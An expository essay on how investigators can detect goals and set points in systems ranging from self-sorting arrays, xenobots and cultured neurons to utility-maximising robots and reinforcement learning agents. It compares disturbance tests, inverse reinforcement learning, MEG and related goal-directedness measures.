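A good way to check the procedure is to try it on a system whose rules are fully known. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, did something similar with short programs that sort lists of numbers. Normally one program moves all the numbers, but in this study each number was a "cell" that moved itself by one of three rules. A bubble cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. An insertion cell moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once the cells to its left are in order. A selection cell has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with the cell there if that cell has a larger value.

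Zhang and colleagues then froze some of the cells. With one, two or three frozen cells that others could still push aside, arrays of bubble cells finished with an average of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 ordering errors, compared with 2.24, 4.36 and 13.24 for arrays of selection cells. When nothing could move the frozen cells, selection cells did best. With either kind of frozen cell, the self-moving cells made fewer errors than the traditional programs.

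Freezing a cell disables an effector, so it doesn't test what the array regulates. The simplest disturbance would be to swap two cells in a sorted array of bubble cells, which would restore the order under the published rules. Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithms as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no step checks whether a move has helped. This seems too strong for bubble cells, which keep comparing themselves with their neighbours and stop moving when the order is right. Each pair has something like a set point, supplied by the programmers, but no part of the array measures the order of the whole.

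More surprisingly, an array sometimes became less ordered for a while before improving, although nobody had programmed it to. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification. Their index measures how far the later gain exceeds the earlier loss, so a score of 0.24 means the gain was 24% larger. For bubble cells, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. This rise is evidence against aimless wandering, but foresight isn't needed to explain it. When a frozen cell blocks a cell's best move, the cell makes the next move its rule allows, and the array may lose some order before other cells catch up. The traditional bubble and insertion programs also backtracked more when there were more frozen cells.

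The other claim is that cells with the same rule tend to cluster. Zhang and colleagues mixed two kinds of cell at random and measured the share of neighbours that were of the same kind. This was 0.5 at the start and finish, as expected by chance. The table shows how high it rose in between, compared with control arrays in which the two "kinds" followed identical rules.

| Cells mixed | Peak with different rules | Peak with identical rules |
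|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Even meaningless labels gave peaks well above 0.5, probably because a peak is measured at the moment in a run when chance produced the most clustering. Without the controls, the effect would have looked two or three times as large as it was.

Zhang and colleagues consider a fairly mundane explanation for the remaining difference. Selection cells need fewer than half as many swaps as the other two kinds, so they may reach their part of the array first and sit together until the slower cells arrive. To see how far clustering would go if sorting didn't break it up, the researchers used arrays with ten copies of each value. In these arrays, clusters lasted to the end in mixtures that included selection cells. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such behaviour can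 be directed at a specific level of clustering, such as 0.69.

A level that a process happens to reach isn't a set point, though, and they report no attempt to disturb the clustering. Under the rules, cells with equal values never swap, so if an experimenter broke up the clusters in a finished array by exchanging cells of equal value, the clusters would stay broken up. Clustering is therefore a behaviour of these arrays rather than something they regulate.

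### Xenobots and anthrobots

Xenobots are small living machines built from the cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Joshua Bongard used an evolutionary program to design shapes that moved in simulation, then built some of them from skin and heart muscle cells. Later versions made only of skin tissue assembled themselves into balls, grew beating hairs called cilia and swam. They closed deep cuts within minutes, and balls of about 3,000 cells swept loose frog cells into piles, some of which became new swimming xenobots.

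A xenobot recovers its shape after being cut, so body shape is a reasonable candidate for a regulated variable. But clumps of embryonic cells tend to round up because the cells stick together, much as surface tension rounds a drop of water, so recovering a ball shape is weak evidence of a set point. Stronger evidence would be a xenobot with a less compact shape, such as a horseshoe, returning to that shape after losing one arm. The piles of loose cells are even weaker evidence, because anything that swims among loose particles may push them together. If xenobots regulated the size of a pile, they would restore it after an experimenter removed part of the pile.

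In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya and colleagues reported that single adult human airway cells grew into anthrobots, balls of cells 30 to 500 micrometres across that swam at 5 to 50 micrometres a second. Some went in tight loops and others in straight lines, depending largely on their shape and the arrangement of their cilia. When the researchers placed clusters of anthrobots on a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells, the nerve cells grew back across the gap beneath them.

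The experiment shows that anthrobots can help nerve cells grow, which could be a side effect of touching the cells or of substances the anthrobots release. To show that they regulate the width of the gap in a wound, someone would have to vary that width and find that the anthrobots did more or less of something in response. So far, there is evidence of interesting behaviour in both xenobots and anthrobots, but not of a set point.

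### Neurons playing Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes under the culture signalled the ball's position, and a computer moved the paddle according to activity in certain regions of the culture. A hit produced a brief, predictable pulse, while a miss produced four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. Rallies became longer after about five minutes of play but stayed short. Cultures that received no feedback didn't improve in the same way.

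The researchers based this feedback on active inference. If that theory applies here, the cultures hit the ball to regulate how unpredictable their input is. The improvement fits this idea, but the cultures might instead have been responding to the length or pattern of the stimulation after a miss. An experimenter could give the unpredictable stimulation after hits instead of misses. If the cultures are avoiding it, they should learn to miss. The experimenter could also add unpredictable stimulation during play and look for activity that reduces it.

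The boundary of this system is also unclear, because the loop that plays Pong includes the chip and the program as well as the neurons. The program determines which neural activity moves the paddle, so the same culture with different software might appear to have a different goal.

Critics mostly objected to the paper's language. Its title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and in 2023 Fuat Balcı and many colleagues argued that the results didn't justify calling the culture sentient or intelligent. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but few readers would take the word that way. The objection is fair, but it doesn't challenge the evidence of learning. The experiment shows that feedback changed behaviour, but not yet which variable, if any, the cultures hold near a set point.

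### The cognitive light cone

Once an investigator has found a system's goal, she can compare it with the goals of other systems. Levin proposes comparing them by size. He uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the region of space and time that contains the events a system can measure and tries to regulate. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or that it could affect. A tick's cognitive light cone is small because it senses only what is close by and has little memory. A dog's extends further, but a dog probably can't be concerned with what will happen next month in the next town. A human's can cover decades and much of the planet.

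Doctor and colleagues add that the cone marks the scale of a system's goals, not how far it can sense or act. A weather satellite, for example, may observe half the Earth but regulate only its orientation and power supply. One could measure the cone by disturbing things at increasing distances or delays until the system stopped responding. For the heated room, the cone would reach a few metres and perhaps an hour.

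But Doctor and colleagues also allow a cone to include states too distant for the agent to interact with. Someone may care about people who will live in a thousand years, for instance. A disturbance test can't detect such a goal directly, so a cone measured by experiment may be smaller than the cone as they define it.

Levin uses the idea to explain cancer. The cells of a healthy body cooperate to maintain organs for decades. If a cell loses its electrical connections to its neighbours, its goals may shrink to its own growth, and the rest of the body becomes its environment. Levin cites experiments in which depolarising certain cells made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like metastatic cancer. In other experiments he cites, changing cells' voltage in the opposite direction stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results suggest that electrical signalling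 helps keep cells cooperating. They don't measure the size of a cell's goals, and a biologist could accept them without using the concept of light cones.

### Stress as a measure of error

Levin and his colleagues use "stress" to mean error, the distance between a system's present state and its set point. Measuring stress could help investigators screen for set points. If a signal rises after many different disturbances and falls as the system recovers, an investigator has reason to think a set point exists before she knows what it is. She would still have to rule out that the signal is a general response to damage.

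In Shreesha and Levin's simulated embryos, cells had to rearrange themselves into a picture of a smiling face, and a cell was stressed whenever it was in the wrong place. Cells already in the right place normally blocked the others, but in some embryos a stressed cell could pass its stress to the cells in its way, which then let it through. Populations of 30-by-30 embryos that shared stress evolved to form the face perfectly after about 400 generations. Embryos whose cells couldn't share stress scored only 0.91 out of 1 after 1,000 generations, less than the 0.975 scored by embryos whose cells couldn't move at all.

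To measure the light cone, Shreesha and Levin recorded the greatest distance at which one cell's movement displaced another. At the first step of development, this was 30 units with shared stress and 5 without. It fell to zero by step 85 with shared stress and by step 10 without. They conclude that sharing stress enlarges the cone. But this distance measures how far a cell's effects reach, which is not the light cone as Doctor and colleagues define it. Cells travelled further in the embryos with shared stress because other cells let them pass. The target was the same face in both cases, and each cell still responded to whether it was in its own correct place.

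Shreesha and Levin also asked whether an observer could work out the target from a map of the stress. For a thumbs-up picture, the map became somewhat more like the target during development, but for the smiling face it became less like it. As the stress disappears, the map empties, and its similarity to any picture then depends mostly on how much of that picture is blank, which may explain why the two trends differ. They compare the hidden target to the privacy of a mind. That seems premature, because they only watched the stress. An observer who moved cells around in a finished embryo and saw which ones went back could reconstruct the face.

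*The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated cells that could send one another a molecule the programmers called stress. The molecule had no assigned meaning at the start, and evolution determined whether the cells used it. Each cell needed energy to survive and received it according to how well its part of the tissue matched a pattern of blue, white and red stripes. The paper focuses on a tissue in which stress had come to rise and fall with the mismatch between the tissue and this pattern, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

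The tissue matched about 95% of the pattern after 90 steps. At step 110, the researchers changed two columns of the red stripe to white. Stress rose, the tissue restored the stripe within ten steps, and stress fell again. Selection had never covered behavior beyond step 100, so it hadn't favored this repair directly. When the researchers turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue died. In runs of 1,000 steps, stress also rose several times without any outside disturbance, beginning at step 285 in one example. An observer who stopped watching at step 200 would have thought the tissue had settled permanently.

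This is better evidence of regulation than the sorting study provides for clustering, because the researchers applied a disturbance and saw both a response and a correction. But the set point came partly from the programmers, who based the energy supply on the striped pattern and gave each cell a reading of how much its patch differed in size from one stripe. The simulation therefore shows that cells with these aids can evolve to maintain a pattern, but not that an unfamiliar tissue contains a comparable target.

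### Choosing tools by persuadability

Levin's axis of persuadability ranks systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. A mechanical clock is at one end, because the only way to change what it does is to alter its parts. A thermostat comes next and needs only a new set point. Many animals learn from rewards and punishments, so a trainer doesn't need to know where the goal is stored. People are at the far end, because they may change their plans after hearing a good argument.

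Levin holds that experiments should decide where a system belongs on a scale from clocks to humans. The best tool is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. An investigator who places a simple device such as a thermostat too close to the human end may waste time trying to reason with it. Placing a system too close to the clock end may lead her to spend years adjusting its parts when changing its set point would have been enough.

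For an unfamiliar system, this suggests trying several tools and comparing how much effort each takes. The Pong experiment treated neurons as trainable, while the planarian experiments with voltage treated a body plan as a setting to rewrite. But success with a tool doesn't prove the theory behind it, so the axis is more useful for choosing what to try than for deciding what a system is. For example, a brief tilt is enough to redirect the ball in the tray with two hollows, yet the tray has no set point.

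### Goals within goals

The parts of a system may regulate different things from the whole. In the striped tissue, each cell regulates its energy, while the tissue maintains a pattern. Levin argues that bodies contain many such overlapping individuals and that an investigator should look for set points at every level.

To separate the levels, she needs disturbances that affect only one of them. She could give the cells in the striped tissue all the energy they need, whatever the pattern, and then damage a stripe. If the cells still repaired it, the pattern would be regulated even when no cell was short of energy. If they didn't, the repairs would look more like a way of getting energy. Pio-Lopez and colleagues found that the cells become stressed at a particular energy level, so feeding them might well stop the repairs.

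A steady state of the whole can also come from parts with opposing goals. Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sorted the numbers in increasing order with cells that sorted them in decreasing order. The three mixtures started at about 50% sorted and settled at 42.5%, 73.7% and 38.3%. No cell had any of these values as its target. As with the heater set to 22 °C and the cooler set to 18 °C, an investigator who measured only the whole might mistake the compromise for a set point. She could test this by removing one kind of cell, since the array would then move towards complete order in one direction.

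Zhang and colleagues predict from their mixed arrays that putting stem cells from two flatworm species with different heads into one body would produce patches of tissue that each resemble one species, even without special molecules that make similar cells stick together. The analogy is loose because the clusters in the arrays were temporary unless values were repeated, but an experiment could test the prediction.

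### Does the goal depend on the observer?

At each stage, the investigator has chosen a variable, a boundary, a time scale or a level. Levin accepts that any estimate of a system's intelligence therefore depends on the observer, and reveals as much about the observer's limitations as about the system. A critic can reply that a goal is then only a way of describing the system. If one observer finds a goal and another doesn't, and neither is wrong, there seems to be no fact about the system that settles whether it has one. An observer with enough freedom to choose variables could also find a goal in anything.

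Levin judges a description by whether it predicts new cases better than its alternatives do, the same practical test he applies to the thermos flask. Zhang and colleagues add that we waste effort if we see goals where there are none, but if we overlook goals that exist, we may miss an easy way to repair tissue, or may treat a being worse than we should.

This answers the objection that an observer can assign any goal to a system, since most invented goals would predict new results badly. It gives less reason to think that a useful description is true. For example, it is often useful to say that water seeks its own level, even though water doesn't compare anything with a target.

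The reply is stronger for set points than for intelligence in general, because the observer chooses what to measure but not the result. Two people who agree on the variable, the boundary, the time scale and the disturbance should find the same gain and the same resting value in the heated room, whatever they think about thermostats. An observer who measured only humidity would find no regulation. A failure to find a goal therefore depends heavily on which variables the observer measured, but a set point that other people can find, move and use to make predictions is much harder to dismiss as a point of view.

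## Choosing between goals that fit the same behaviour

Suppose one robot's goal is to keep ten marbles and another's is to gather as many as it can. In a room with ten marbles on the floor, each robot picks up all ten, so a record of its movements wouldn't show which goal it has. With fifteen on the floor, the first robot stops at ten and the second picks up all fifteen.

A robot that keeps exactly ten marbles and a robot that needs at least ten would both stop collecting at ten. To tell them apart, an experimenter can give each robot fifteen marbles and leave another fifteen on the floor. The first robot gives back five, and the second does nothing. A robot that gathers as many marbles as it can ends up with thirty.

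Economists and computer scientists write such goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In the table, n is the number of marbles the robot holds and m is the number it has picked up itself. The last three columns show how many marbles it ends up holding.

| Goal | Utility | 10 on the floor | 15 on the floor | Handed 15, with 15 on the floor |
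|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ten | −(n − 10)² | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Have at least ten | n up to 10, then always 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Gather as many as possible | n | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Gather while it is worth the effort | 10n − m²/2 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

For the fourth robot, each marble is worth 10 units but takes more effort to pick up than the last. The tenth takes 9.5 units of effort and the eleventh would take 10.5, so the robot stops after picking up ten, however many it already had.

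The keeper's utility peaks at ten. Its slope at n marbles is 2 × (10 − n), which is the error multiplied by a constant. An agent that adds or removes marbles at a rate proportional to this slope is therefore a feedback loop with a set point of ten, and a sharper peak means a higher gain. In this sense, a set point is a special case of a utility function, one with a peak. The gatherer's slope is 1 everywhere, so it always has a reason to pick up another marble.

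An agent's utility can peak at some amount even if the agent stores no target. If the fourth robot starts with nothing, its utility also peaks at ten, but only because value and effort happen to balance there. If picking up marbles took half the effort, it would collect twenty. An agent can also have a set point without showing a visible peak. A keeper with a set point of 1,000 would act like the gatherer in all three situations, just as a high jumper with an unreachable set point acts like one with none.

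### Goals that a search for set points misses

The disturbance test looks for a value that the system restores after a push in either direction. A maximiser reverses losses but not gains, so an experimenter who pushes only one way can mistake it for a system with a set point. If she keeps taking marbles from the gatherer and dropping them on the floor, it picks them up and returns to fifteen. It stops at fifteen only because there are no more marbles in the room, and if she adds some, the gatherer takes those as well.

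Exploring is even harder to detect as regulation, because an explorer leaves a state once it knows it well. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, gives formulas for two goals of this kind. The first is curiosity, which rewards an agent when its predictions fail. In the simplest case:

curiosity reward = −log q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome the agent thought 50% likely gives a reward of 1 bit, and one it thought 99% likely gives about 0.01 bits. A familiar place therefore stops being rewarding, and the agent moves on. An experimenter could make a familiar place unpredictable again and see whether the agent comes back.

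The second goal is empowerment, which is high when an agent has many options with predictable results:

empowerment = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the agent's later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once its actions are known. The formula uses the mix of actions that makes the difference between them largest. An agent in an open space with four reliable moves has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it where it is, its empowerment drops to 1.58 bits. If a strong wind carried it to a random place whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero. An agent that seeks empowerment might reopen a door that someone had shut, which would look like regulation, but it wouldn't close extra doors that someone had opened.

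Kapelko then defines agency as a balance between curiosity and empowerment, and proposes scoring a system by how close its reward is to this ideal. Kapelko admits that the definition has weak formal foundations. It also has a sign problem. The agent is supposed to minimise a weighted sum that includes empowerment, so it would try to give up its options unless empowerment's weight is negative. Kapelko supports the definition with a table that matches common goals, such as acquiring resources, to one or both drives, but not with measurements of any system.

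One-off tasks have no set point because nothing needs restoring once the agent has finished. If a robot delivers a parcel and someone carries it back to the depot, the robot will fetch it again if its goal is to keep the parcel at the address, but will do nothing if its goal was to deliver it once.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) base their account of goals on succeeding at least once. They show that an agent with such a goal can look irrational. Suppose its first attempt succeeds 90% of the time, but it can't tell whether it has succeeded. Action A would bring a second success if the first attempt worked, but only action B would bring a first success if it failed. The agent should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who assumed it wanted as many successes as possible would think it had badly misjudged the odds.

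### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program searches for the behaviour that earns an agent the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the investigator starts with the behaviour and a description of the environment, and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. Because the reward can take almost any form, this method can find goals of maximising a quantity as well as goals of keeping it at a set point.

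In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. If every outcome earns the same reward, no behaviour is better than any other, so a constant reward fits everything an agent could do. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the investigator, not the behaviour. All four utility functions in the table fit the behaviour in the room with ten marbles, and so does a constant one.

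Some different-looking rewards also fit the same behaviour everywhere. Suppose a robot starts in room A, walks through room B to room C and stays there, and each reward counts for 10% less with every step the robot waits for it. The table gives two rewards that make this route the best one.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.5 |
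| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |

The second reward makes it look as if the robot likes entering B and dislikes going on to C. But the walk from A to C is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the second. Walking to B and waiting there forever is worth nothing under either. The second reward is the first with this term added:

0.9 × Φ(next room) − Φ(present room)

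Here Φ is 5 for room B and 0 for the others. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that adding a term of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best, whatever the layout of the rooms. Kapelko proposes using a method from Joar Skalse and colleagues to remove such differences before comparing rewards.

The walking robot would behave the same way under either reward even if someone added a door or a fourth room, so an investigator who only wants to predict its behaviour needn't choose between them. She does need to choose between the keeper's goal and the gatherer's, because they lead to different behaviour as soon as there are eleven marbles. Skalse and colleagues have studied this distinction in general. They worked out which ambiguities each kind of data leaves in the inferred reward, and which uses of that reward the ambiguities affect.

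An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose each robot chooses between two bags of marbles, and chooses the worse bag more often when the difference in utility is small. A standard formula for this is:

chance of choosing the better bag = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in utility))

If the bags hold nine and ten marbles, the difference in value is 1 for both robots, and each chooses the ten 73% of the time. If they hold eight and ten, the difference is 2 for the gatherer and 4 for the keeper, so the gatherer chooses the ten 88% of the time and the keeper 98%. The investigator can therefore tell the two goals apart without offering more than ten marbles, but only if she is right about how the robots make mistakes.

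Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that without that assumption, any goal fits any behaviour. They described an agent as a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. Any goal can produce the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A robot that picks up every marble may like marbles and choose well, or it may dislike marbles and always choose the worst option. Watching the robot in a new room can't show which description is right, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because the second description is about as simple as the first.

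This problem matters for helping the robot, though not for predicting it, because under the second description a helper should take its marbles away. Set points raise the same problem, since one could describe a thermostat as disliking 20 °C and always failing to avoid it. Control theorists rule this out by defining the goal as the value at which correction stops, which is reasonable but isn't an empirical finding.

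### Comparing a goal with a plain rule

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system has a goal. Other methods test whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple rule. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought this stance was justified when it predicted the system better than a mechanical description did.

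The comparison needs some limit on what counts as a goal. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* discusses an argument by Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One can always choose a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Such a goal is as complicated as the behaviour and predicts nothing new.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use probabilities to make the comparison. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve a goal. If the two descriptions start with equal odds, then:

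probability of agent = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same average over all the device rules.

They tested this on a simulated object moving through a grid. The device rules based each move on the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. The agents headed for one of four coloured balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the moves' probability under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

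| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A system that moves randomly comes out as 92% likely to be a device, although neither description predicts its movement well. The result only compares the two sets of models, so a system could also look like a device because its real goal wasn't on the list.

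In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent with a single goal scored 92.14, worse than the device's 64.49 because lower scores are better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals, its score improved to 30.30. Their formula gives a change of goal at step t a probability of 1 / (t + 1), so each change carries a penalty. Investigators could penalise changes in a set point in a similar way, because a set point that can move without penalty can fit any record.

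Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". Their method therefore can't replace the disturbance test for simple regulators. The result also depends on how they penalise complicated descriptions. They note that if the penalty on an agent description leaves out the computation needed to find the best action, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate.

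McGregor and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. They prove that for any system that always responds in the same way to the same history, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the single best choice. They construct one by supposing the system believes that any other action would immediately ruin its chances forever. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that a system belongs to a special class of agents. Orseau and colleagues can still make the strong reply that this invented belief is too complicated to be a good explanation, but that reply relies on their penalty for complexity. McGregor and colleagues agree that such beliefs would rarely be useful, and say that their framework doesn't yet show which descriptions are better.

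Less far-fetched beliefs can also make different goals produce the same behaviour. A gatherer that believes an alarm will sound if it holds more than ten marbles would behave like the keeper in all three situations. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to change the belief, perhaps by letting the robot watch another robot hold twelve marbles without setting off an alarm.

Random behaviour doesn't rule out a goal either. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) discuss a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. In a simple form, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to choose at random at each exit, with a one-in-two chance of turning off, which gives him a one-in-four chance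 of taking the right exit.

### Measuring how strongly behaviour points to a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They first work out how an agent with a given utility function would behave at every level of competence, while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. For a single decision, the probability of each action is proportional to:

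e^(β × expected utility)

A β of zero means random choice, and a very large β means that the agent almost always chooses the best action. The score is:

MEG = average of log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of options)

The score uses the β that best predicts the behaviour. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two options. A goal that the system can't affect scores zero.

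Applied to the marbles, with the decision being how many to take, the formula gives:

| Behaviour | Keep ten | Have at least ten | Gather as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 of 10 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Takes 10 of 15 | 2.77 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Takes 15 of 15 | below 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.77 |

In the first room, the three goals get the same score. In the second, "have at least ten" gets a low score even when a robot satisfies it perfectly, because six of the sixteen choices would satisfy it and MEG gives higher scores to goals that are harder to achieve by accident.

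MacDermott and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the true reward fell. The score stayed higher when they had the program search for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its route better than the real one did. An investigator could use the high score to predict the route, but would be wrong to conclude that the agent didn't value the other squares.

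MEG also gives the same score to an agent that does as badly as possible and one that does as well as possible. A robot that takes every marble therefore scores just as high for disliking marbles as for liking them, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that gives negative scores to agents that do worse than chance, but using it means assuming that agents try to succeed.

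The choice of variables matters as much as it does in the disturbance test. If an investigator includes the system's own actions among the possible goals, any fully predictable system gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to act as it does. If she leaves out the relevant variable, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also applies only to the conditions in which she observed the behaviour. To calculate it, she needs to be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a recording alone isn't enough.

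### Changing what the actions do

A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy (the rule that links what they observe to what they do) if their actions affected the world differently.

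In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it, compared with 30% for choosing left. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, getting the cheese was part of the reason for its choice.

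This method can also separate means from ends. To find out whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse goes, and then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, position was only a means of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG can't always separate means from ends. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

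A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching the cooler on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues would count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. The thermostat still passes the disturbance test when it has an ordinary heater.

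The two results are compatible because the tests change different things. The disturbance test changes the temperature, and the thermostat's fixed rule corrects for that. Kenton and colleagues change the effect of the system's actions and check whether its rule changes in response. A fixed feedback loop can often cope if its actions become weaker or stronger, as when a heater loses some of its power, but not if their effect reverses. Failing this second test shows that the system doesn't change its rule when the old one stops working, which isn't evidence against a set point.

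Their method is hard to use in practice because the system has to learn about each change before the experimenter measures its response. The experimenter also has to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that one can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only if the description includes them.

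### Measuring how well a system reaches its goal

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin suggests judging a system's intelligence by how well it gets to better states without becoming stuck on the way. A dog behind a fence may have to walk away from its food to reach it, for example. In 2025, Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin turned this idea into a measure of search efficiency:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost to the system)

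If a random walker needed 10,000 steps on average to find food and an amoeba needed 50, the amoeba's search efficiency would be about 2.3, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The investigator has to know the goal to calculate this, so the measure is more useful for comparing abilities than for discovering goals. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also beat a random walk, so a high value doesn't rule out passive stability.

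### Which experiment to run next

The methods need different information and miss different things.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance test | A suspected variable and a way to push it | Set points | Maximising, exploring and one-off tasks |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour, the environment and an assumption about mistakes | Rewards that fit | Whether there is a goal at all |
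| Agent or device | Behaviour, the environment and lists of goals and rules | Whether a goal predicts better than a rule | Goals that aren't on the list |
| MEG | Behaviour, chosen variables and a way to run other policies | How strongly behaviour points to a goal | Means and ends, and behaviour in new conditions |
| Changing what actions do | A system that can learn about the change | Outcomes that guide its choices | Regulators with fixed rules |
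| Search efficiency | A known goal and the cost of random search | How well the system reaches it | What the goal is |

The best next experiment is usually the one whose predicted results differ most across the remaining goals. If the four goals in the first table are equally likely, the room with ten marbles provides no information, because all four goals lead to the same result. The room with fifteen separates the gatherer from the other three and provides 0.81 bits on average. Handing the robots a surplus leads to a different result for each goal, so it provides the full 2 bits.

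She should then add simple rules to the list, such as picking up ten marbles and stopping. A device that follows this rule would end up with twenty-five after the surplus, as would the robot that balances value against effort. Making marbles easier to pick up would distinguish the two, because the device would still pick up ten and the robot would pick up more.

A robot that gives back the surplus still may not have a set point of ten. A robot whose bag holds only ten marbles would also end up with ten in all three situations, because the rest would fall out. An observer could test for this by giving the robot a larger bag, or by making its counter read five too high. If the robot compares the count with a stored target of ten, it will still stop at ten with the larger bag, but at five with the altered counter. If the bag was the only limit, the robot will carry on until the bag is full in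 both tests.

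## Finding the goals of agents trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program lets an agent act in an environment and rewards it according to the results. If the agent is a neural network, the program adjusts the network's connections so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Later rewards usually count for less. As with any training objective, the network may never sense the reward. The reward therefore explains why training favoured a behaviour, but not what guides the behaviour afterwards. For example, if a robot rewarded for finding marbles always found them under a red lamp, training would also strengthen any tendency to walk towards red lamps.

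### Agents with a known set point

An investigator can first try her methods on agents whose set points she can look up. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a reward with a set point built in. An animal's "drive" measures how far its internal variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, are from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

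drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

Here h₁ is the value of the first variable and h₁* is its set point. The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows, and if both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points. Suppose an agent has set points of 10 for both food and water, but has only 7 of food and 6 of water. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal worth three units of food lowers the drive to 4 and gives a reward of 1. A second meal raises food to 13 and the drive back to 5, which gives a reward of −1.

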